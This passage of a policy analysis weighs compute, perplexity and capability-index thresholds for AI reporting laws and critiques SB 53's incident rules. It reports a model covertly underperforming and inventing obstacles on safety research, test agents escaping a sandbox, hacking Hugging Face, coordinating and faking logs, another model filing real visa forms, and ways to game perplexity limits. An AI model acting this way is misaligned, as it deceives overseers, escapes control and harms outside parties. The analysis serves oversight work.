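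To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a text that the developer kept out of the training data and gives it to the base model, which is the model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all N tokens:

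log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

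OpenAI gives GPT-3.5 a log-perplexity (loss) of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (figures listed in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

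Perplexity is a convenient measure because it requires no tasks or graders, and a second run on the same text should give almost the same figure. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations does not capture.

A better perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers, though, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. The first gives the right option a probability of 55% every time, so it gets all ten right, with a log-perplexity of 0.60. The second gives the right option 95% on nine questions and 5% on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but it has a better log-perplexity of 0.35 because it is so confident on the other nine.

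### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The figures for OpenAI's models support this objection. The table gives them as reported by a Chinese technology column, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

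| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If a law required a report for any model with a loss below 0.89, OpenAI would have had to report GPT-4.5 but not o1 or o3, even though both were more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

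Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a perplexity threshold would miss. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the public index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so a regulator who looked only at perplexity would have missed about half of the progress. Two years after a legislature set a fixed perplexity threshold, models just outside it would score about 14 points higher than such models did at the start. Ivanov doubts whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models.

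Developers could also game a perplexity threshold. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing one but can still be extremely capable. A developer could also do this more subtly, by training its model to give each token containing a Z a probability of one in a million. If such tokens make up 1% of the text, each adds 13.8 to the sum instead of perhaps 0.8, which raises the average by 0.13. A model at 0.76 would then appear at 0.89, close to GPT-4.

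Larsen and his co-authors think auditors who read the training code and data would probably notice anything so crude. They are less sure what would count as gaming if a company changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained its model to predict several tokens at once. They still support perplexity limits as part of a larger scheme.

Some of the objections matter much less for a reporting duty than for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that companies held back on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and would save up better training methods for later. A company that only has to send a notice can carry on with pretraining, so it has little reason to do either. But models that the measure misses are just as serious a problem for a reporting trigger, because a model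 like o3 would go unreported.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index of test results reflects what reinforcement learning adds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was designed to compare models over several years. No single benchmark allows this, because a benchmark can't separate two models that both score near zero or both score near 100%.

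Their method assumes that each model has one number for its capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, with random guessing left out, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

If two benchmarks both have a slope of 1.5, a model with a capability of 2 should score 82% on the one with a difficulty of 1 and 18% on the one with a difficulty of 3. Software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores, which in this study came from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Models can be compared without all being tested on the same benchmarks, just as chess players can have comparable ratings without having played each other.

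The index has the faults of the benchmarks it is built from. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and few benchmarks resemble messy real work. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on one called MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, and companies have stopped reporting their results. Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding harder benchmarks. Each time it refits the scores, old models' numbers may shift a little, so a law that used the index would have to name a version.

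A single number also hides specialised abilities. A model that was very good at designing viruses and mediocre at everything else would get a mediocre score. Toh and Jain would use training compute as a minimum criterion and, at the highest level, give more weight to tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons.

### How elicitation changes the score

Every test result also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. The software around the model makes a large difference. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a programming benchmark, with one early set of supporting software and 28.3% with another. The amount of computing also matters. In December 2024, the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark reported that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% within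 their cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

Further training can change a score even more. In Kaplan's figures, o3 scores 22 index points higher than GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning, as the two models' pretraining was about equally good. A regulator who had tested GPT-4o in 2024 would have learned little about what OpenAI could soon build from a similar base.

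Poor elicitation nearly always understates what a model can do, because a tester may miss an ability the model has but can't bring out one it lacks. Other errors inflate scores, for instance when the test questions were in the training data. Even so, a regulator should treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one.

### Comparing models with transmitters

Radio inspectors everywhere measure power in watts, or in decibels calculated from watts, but AI testers have no agreed unit. Epoch AI used four metrics to study whether progress had accelerated. Log-perplexity depends on how a company splits text into tokens, even though it looks like a physical quantity. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing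 the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference. Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind, but the companies haven't agreed to make one. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

This part of the problem can be solved. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could quite easily assemble one dataset for all the leading companies.

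Calibration is harder, because a laboratory can check its radio receiver against a signal of known strength, but nobody has a model of known ability. As a substitute, a regulator could have every laboratory run the same open-weight model through its tests. If one laboratory got 40% and the rest got 55%, something would be wrong with its setup. This comparison would reveal faulty equipment and software, but not a failure to draw out some other model's full ability.

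Both kinds of measurement are fairly repeatable if the conditions stay the same, though a model that answers with some randomness will score slightly differently each time. AI testers can also calculate a margin of error. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range of 151.54 to 158.38. According to Ivanov, Epoch AI puts the frontier's progress at 16.6 points a year, so the range covers about five months of progress, which is tolerable for an early warning.

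A measurement of a model can go out of date sooner than a measurement of a transmitter. A transmitter's power stays roughly the same until the transmitter develops a fault or somebody modifies it, while users can connect a model to new tools the day after a test. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. They conclude that tests of an open-weight model reveal little about the altered copies other people will make. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks.

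A neighbour with a receiver can measure a radio signal without the operator's permission. Outsiders can test a model that is published or available to customers, but before release only the developer can give them access. Perplexity is even harder for them to measure, because companies with closed models rarely let anyone use the base model. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on private information. A law based on test results would therefore need to give somebody other than the developer a right of access.

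### Models that react to the test

An AI model's performance can change with the apparent purpose of a test, even if nobody wanted it to. A transmitter doesn't react to being measured, though its operator can lower the power when an inspector arrives. Engineers can also build a machine that recognises a test. People at Volkswagen chose to install software that did this in diesel cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

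OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when it helped with safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how they gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research to make models more capable. It didn't mention that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to catch it.

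If a law had required a report for any model that completed at least 13% of these items, whether OpenAI had to report would have depended on the wording of the instructions. Researchers who saw only the lower score would have underestimated Astra by more than a third. Because Astra didn't openly refuse, the result would have looked like a lack of ability.

The study is weaker evidence about tests for dangerous abilities. Astra's drop in performance was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI didn't find that Astra recognised a capability test and lowered its score to escape regulation. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so not all models behave this way. OpenAI traced the gap's growth to reinforcement learning but didn't find the exact cause.

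Still, tests for dangerous abilities are likely to raise similar ethical doubts. A tester who wants to know whether a model can help make a pathogen has to ask it to do something its training discourages. Developers can test a version of the model trained not to refuse, but it may still quietly underperform. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

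A partial remedy is to present each task with several different purposes and count the highest score. For Astra, that score would have been 16%. Testers can't try every framing, so even the highest score may be too low.

### The margin a noisy test needs

Radio measurements are imprecise too. In the dispute over interference temperature, NTIA warned that an antenna pointing the wrong way could give a reading more than 100 times too low. The 2011 edition of the international standard CISPR 16-4-2 allows an uncertainty of 6.3 dB, a factor of about four in power, for a common laboratory test of the stray signals that equipment gives off. A laboratory with a larger uncertainty has to add the excess to its reading before comparing it with the limit. Regulators have enforced radio limits for decades despite errors of this size, so noise alone is not a reason to reject capability tests.

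AI testers can handle random error in a similar way. Suppose a legislature wants reports on models that can complete at least 50% of some set of dangerous tasks. If the tester uses 100 independent tasks, the standard error for a model right at 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. With the trigger at 50%, that model would score too low to be reported about half the time by chance. To detect it 95% of the time, the legislature has to set the trigger about 1.65 standard errors lower, at 42%.

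| Number of tasks | Standard error | Trigger that catches a 50% model 95% of the time | Chance that a 40% model sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 42% | 38% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 46% | 1% |
| 1,600 | 1.25 points | 47.9% | Almost none |

The margin shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and with 400 tasks there would be few unnecessary reports on models at 40%.

More tasks don't correct for poor elicitation. If a model underperforms in the way Astra did, testing it on 1,600 tasks gives a very precise score that is far too low. Suppose the legislature wants to allow for a shortfall of that size. A model that could complete 50% of the tasks might then score only 50 × 10/16, or 31%. With 400 tasks and a further allowance for chance, the trigger has to be at 27.5%. A model that could complete only 30%, and performed at its full ability, would reach that trigger 87% of the time.

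That margin is acceptable if crossing the threshold leads to a short notice or a second round of tests, because a false alarm then does little harm. A threshold this low would be indefensible if crossing it blocked the model.

The legislature also has to decide which end of the margin of error must reach the threshold. For a light duty, it could require a report whenever the upper end does. With a threshold of 155 on the Epoch index, Google would have had to report Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.99 with a range extending to 158.38. A developer that ran only a few tests would have a wider range and be more likely to have to report, which would give it a reason to test thoroughly.

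A heavy duty should apply only if the lower end of the range exceeds the threshold, as in de Vries's proposal for interference claims. This protects developers from expensive mistakes, but it also rewards careless testing, because a developer could use fewer tasks to widen the range and escape the duty. A law with this rule would have to set a minimum number of tasks and specify the tools, computing time and framings that testers must try.

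## Checking reports and revising the threshold

A regulator can catch a developer that undercounts its compute only if the regulator has a source of information other than the developer. Radio administrations have one because interference reaches other people's receivers, but AI regulators mostly don't. In 2026, California's reporting law also failed to cover an incident that the whole industry knew about.

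### How a radio dispute proceeds

When a government registers a frequency, it establishes a basis for any later dispute. According to ITU, the government must notify the Radiocommunication Bureau of a station that could cause harmful interference to another country's services. If the Bureau's finding is favourable, other governments must take the station into account when they assign their own frequencies. If a station departs from the rules, the Bureau records it for information only.

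Suppose a registered coastal station starts missing ships' calls because of an unfamiliar signal. Its government sends a complaint report to the government whose station it suspects. That government must acknowledge the complaint as soon as possible, but doing so doesn't mean it accepts responsibility. If the interference affects a safety service, the government must also investigate promptly and fix the problem. Monitoring stations or the operators can sometimes settle the matter directly.

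Often the victim doesn't know where the signal comes from. A direction-finding station compares the signal at several antennas to find its bearing, which gives a line on the map. A second station's line crosses the first at the transmitter. If two stations are 100 km apart on an east-west line, and the western one receives the signal from the north-east and the eastern one from the north-west, the transmitter is about 71 km from each. At that distance an error of one degree moves a line by 1.2 km, so somebody with a portable receiver may have to finish the search.

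Governments contribute monitoring stations to an international system, and the Bureau can ask them for help with a case. Some of these stations also look for problems before anyone complains. One programme identifies shortwave stations that break the rules and shares the data with governments that have no monitoring equipment. Another has monitored the satellite distress-beacon band at 406 MHz since 1987.

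If neither the Bureau nor the Radio Regulations Board can resolve a case, it may go to a world conference. The procedure is good for establishing where a signal comes from and which station has the better legal claim, but it carries no penalty, so a government that ignores the findings can keep transmitting.

### Who would notice an unreported training run?

An unreported training run has no victim to complain about it. Ten thousand of the leading AI chips of 2023, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 14 megawatts, so the electricity company would notice them. But it couldn't tell whether the chips were being used to train one large model, train many small ones or answer customers' questions, so regulators have to look for other evidence.

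| Means of checking | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records | Compute, test results, incidents | The company creates and keeps them | EU providers must document their models; California penalises false statements |
| Cloud providers | Heavy use of chips by a customer | Misses companies with their own data centres | Proposed |
| Auditors | Whether a company does what it has promised | Depends on access | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028; voluntary in California |
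| Whistleblowers | Hidden runs and false reports | Somebody has to take the risk | California protects some staff specifically |
| Chips that meter their own work | The operations a chip has performed | Needs more research | Proposed |

California relies mainly on company records. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and its penalties also cover false and misleading statements. Outsiders can't compare the reports with other evidence, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from 2027.

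Cloud providers could confirm some of the reported figures. In a 2023 paper listed by GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the American government make computing providers check who their customers are. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed a similar rule on operators of large computing clusters, but SB 53 has no such rule.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53 would also have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that two newer Californian laws create a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors and, from 2029, a compulsory register of people who audit AI. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

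Whistleblowers may be the best way to discover a training run that a company wants to hide, since training a large model takes many people. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who books the chips might know about an unreported run but fall outside that group, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protection late in its passage, as the California State Assembly recorded. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises these late changes for narrowing who qualifies.

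### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave one another notes, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

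Hugging Face detected the breach and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. As in a radio complaint, the victim noticed the effect before anyone had publicly identified the source. But outsiders learned of the agents' activity only because the agents attacked a company that could detect them. If the agents had reached the internet and done nothing conspicuous, outsiders might never have known. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

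SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt, as McGuireWoods notes. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had examined the definition of a critical safety incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it arguable that no duty to report applied. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

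The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: a death or injury after somebody gains access to a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. It has three conditions:

- **The model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring.** In July nobody outside knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later reported that they had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes this condition easier to meet.
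- **The deception happens outside a test designed to produce it.** This was arguably true. The test was meant to bring out hacking skill in a controlled environment, and nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company.
- **The incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was limited and the law sets its threshold for a catastrophe so high.

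The definition of an incident caused this gap, so a lower compute threshold would not have closed it. Legislators had restricted some categories of incident to actual harm in late amendments. The Radio Regulations' definition of harmful interference is broader, because interference only has to endanger a safety service to count.

The fourth category also requires a developer to know too much before it reports. It may take months to establish whether an agent deceived anyone or whether an incident demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to help produce that information. They would have developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure.

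The emergency services office defended the law by saying it was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Worrying about too many reports is reasonable if each one takes a lot of work, but a report currently needs little more than the date and a short description.

OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. It limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The public therefore knows a good deal about the agents' actions but much less about the company's. The agents had also tampered with their own logs, which may be among the company records a regulator relies on.

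Other authorities learned more than California did. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the incident reportable under the AI Act, though future ones may not be. A different incident, described by Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, prompted the US government to act. An Anthropic model, asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form, found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. A White House task force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for it, while three federal agencies published voluntary practices.

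GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from September, recommends making near misses reportable, including those in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. Radio has long had a version of this tracing, since the treaty forbids signals without identification.

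### California's review

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the new auditing laws and recommend further measures. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report with advice from the emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contrasts California's compulsory approach with the voluntary one that has prevailed in Washington.

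The report came out on 18 November. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), it recommends that California:

- require independent oversight and baseline safety standards for all AI developers;
- require independent testing during training and development as well as at deployment;
- expand incident reporting and require verified measures to contain risks;
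- allow the state to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency;
- allow the state to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

The governor's office gave two reasons: models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems in dozens of recent incidents, and companies were increasingly using AI to build new AI. It warned that without strict checks, dangerous incidents could become more frequent, and people could lose track of how AI development was going and then lose control of it.

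Wider incident reporting and testing during training respond to the Hugging Face case, where the harm occurred before release. The shutdown power and the cap are limits rather than reporting triggers, so the state would need stronger evidence to use them. None of these measures is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

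*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published eight days earlier, is more favorable to SB 53. It describes the law as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. It too recommends that California ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The state has hardly started this verification. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

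### Who can change the number

The 10^26 figure is revised through a separate process. The California Department of Technology must deliver the first of its yearly reviews of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. It has to consider international thresholds and align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, so a federal threshold of 10^25, as in Anthropic's draft bill, would be a reason to lower California's figure. But the department can only recommend changes. The legislature has to pass a bill to make them, and Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* doubts that the department will persuade the legislature.

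The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. They have three months to object and can extend that by three more. Under the AI Act, the Commission must use this power to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. As of July 2026, two years after the Act came into force, the threshold had not changed.

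The numerical limits in the Radio Regulations change more slowly than either. The 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference will not act on its studies of the limits for satellite constellations, so those limits will be about 30 years old before a conference can replace them.

Delay matters more for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the central estimate in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, a threshold loses accuracy at these rates:

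| Who changes the number | Typical delay | Fall in the compute needed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty conference | Four years | 64 times |
| California's legislature, by ordinary bill | One year from the recommendation | 2.8 times |
| European Commission, by delegated act | Three to six months from adoption | 1.3 to 1.7 times |

A slow procedure suits satellites because they may operate for 15 years, and their owners need to know that the limits will last. AI developers plan over shorter periods, but they still reserve chips and budgets months ahead. A government can protect those plans by applying a revised threshold only to training runs that start some months later. This would keep the threshold far more accurate than waiting for a treaty conference to change it.

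The European case suggests that a fast procedure isn't enough if nobody has to use it. California sets a fixed date for advice but gives no power to act on it. A legislature could combine the Commission's power with California's deadline and limit how far officials may change the threshold. A proposed ballot initiative on file with the California Attorney General would do part of this by letting a commission adjust a threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation and define a separate capability threshold using objective, measurable criteria.

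### A model clause

A reporting duty along these lines could read:

1. A developer must notify the Agency before starting a training run whose approved plan takes a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations, or within 14 days after the actual total passes that figure, whichever comes first. The notice must give the total, the inputs to the calculation and the name of any larger model whose outputs the developer used for training.
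2. A developer must send the same notice for a model below that figure within 14 days after a test shows that the model reaches a score the Agency has published for a dangerous ability. The Agency may test any published model, and may demand access to any other if it gives written reasons.
3. Anyone who develops or operates an AI model, whatever its training compute, must inform the Agency within 72 hours after learning that the model has killed or seriously injured someone, entered a computer system without permission or escaped from an environment meant to contain it. This duty includes incidents during training, testing and internal use. A fuller account must follow within 30 days. A report is not an admission of fault.
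4. By 1 July 2028, and every year after that, the Agency must publish its evidence and either confirm or change the figure in paragraph 1. The figure must stay between 10^24 and 10^26, and a change applies only to training runs that start at least six months later.
5. These duties apply whatever the developer's purpose. A notice under paragraph 1 or 2 creates no other duty.

The first paragraph would cover frontier models like those McCandlish disclosed, if they used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. It would also cover many mediocre models, which start-ups would resent. Paragraph 5 addresses most of that complaint if later legislatures keep it unchanged. They may not, because a government that already has a list of developers can easily add duties for them.

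Dishonest developers are harder to deal with. If the Agency discovered one in 20 missing notices, a $1 million fine would cost offenders an average of $50,000 per missing notice, and some companies would pay that to keep a model secret. The clause therefore needs support from whistleblower protection and cloud providers, and it would still be weak against a company that owns its data centres and has loyal staff.

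The capability route is the least predictable part. A developer can't know before training whether it will apply, and a developer that would rather not know can skip the tests. The Agency can test published models itself, but it would have no reason to demand access to a small private model it had never heard of. Poor elicitation would also let some capable models through. The route is worth having mainly because without it the Agency would ignore every efficient model below the threshold.

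Paragraph 3 could produce too many reports. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for such a wide duty, citing University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. But the paper also mentions a Meta agent system with more than four million users. If agents acting for one user in 10,000 entered a system without permission each month, that product alone would generate more than 400 reports a month. The Agency could let companies report minor cases together once a quarter, though it would then have to define "minor".

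The wording also has gaps. Anthropic's visa applications might not count, because the State Department's form was open to the public and the model may not have escaped from anything. A duty to report every unintended action that affects an outsider would cover them, but it would also cover minor errors, such as an agent booking the wrong restaurant. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a similarly broad definition, which includes events that caused harm and events that could have, and notes that there is no agreed standard definition yet.

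Companies may also fear that a report will help somebody sue them. Under the Radio Regulations, governments can acknowledge a complaint without accepting responsibility. The last sentence of paragraph 3 is based on that rule, but it wouldn't stop a court from using the facts in the report. GovAI suggests piloting legal safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. A generous safe harbour would bring in more reports but also shield some careless companies, so it should cover the act of reporting and leave liability for the harm unchanged.

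The review in paragraph 4 lets officials change the figure, and companies will lobby them to do so, most likely to raise it. Requiring published evidence makes it harder to raise the figure quietly. The permitted range also limits how long officials can keep the figure up to date. With a halving time of eight months, a tenfold reduction makes up for only about 27 months of progress. After that, the legislature would have to change the range or accept that the compute trigger was missing more and more of the models it was written for.
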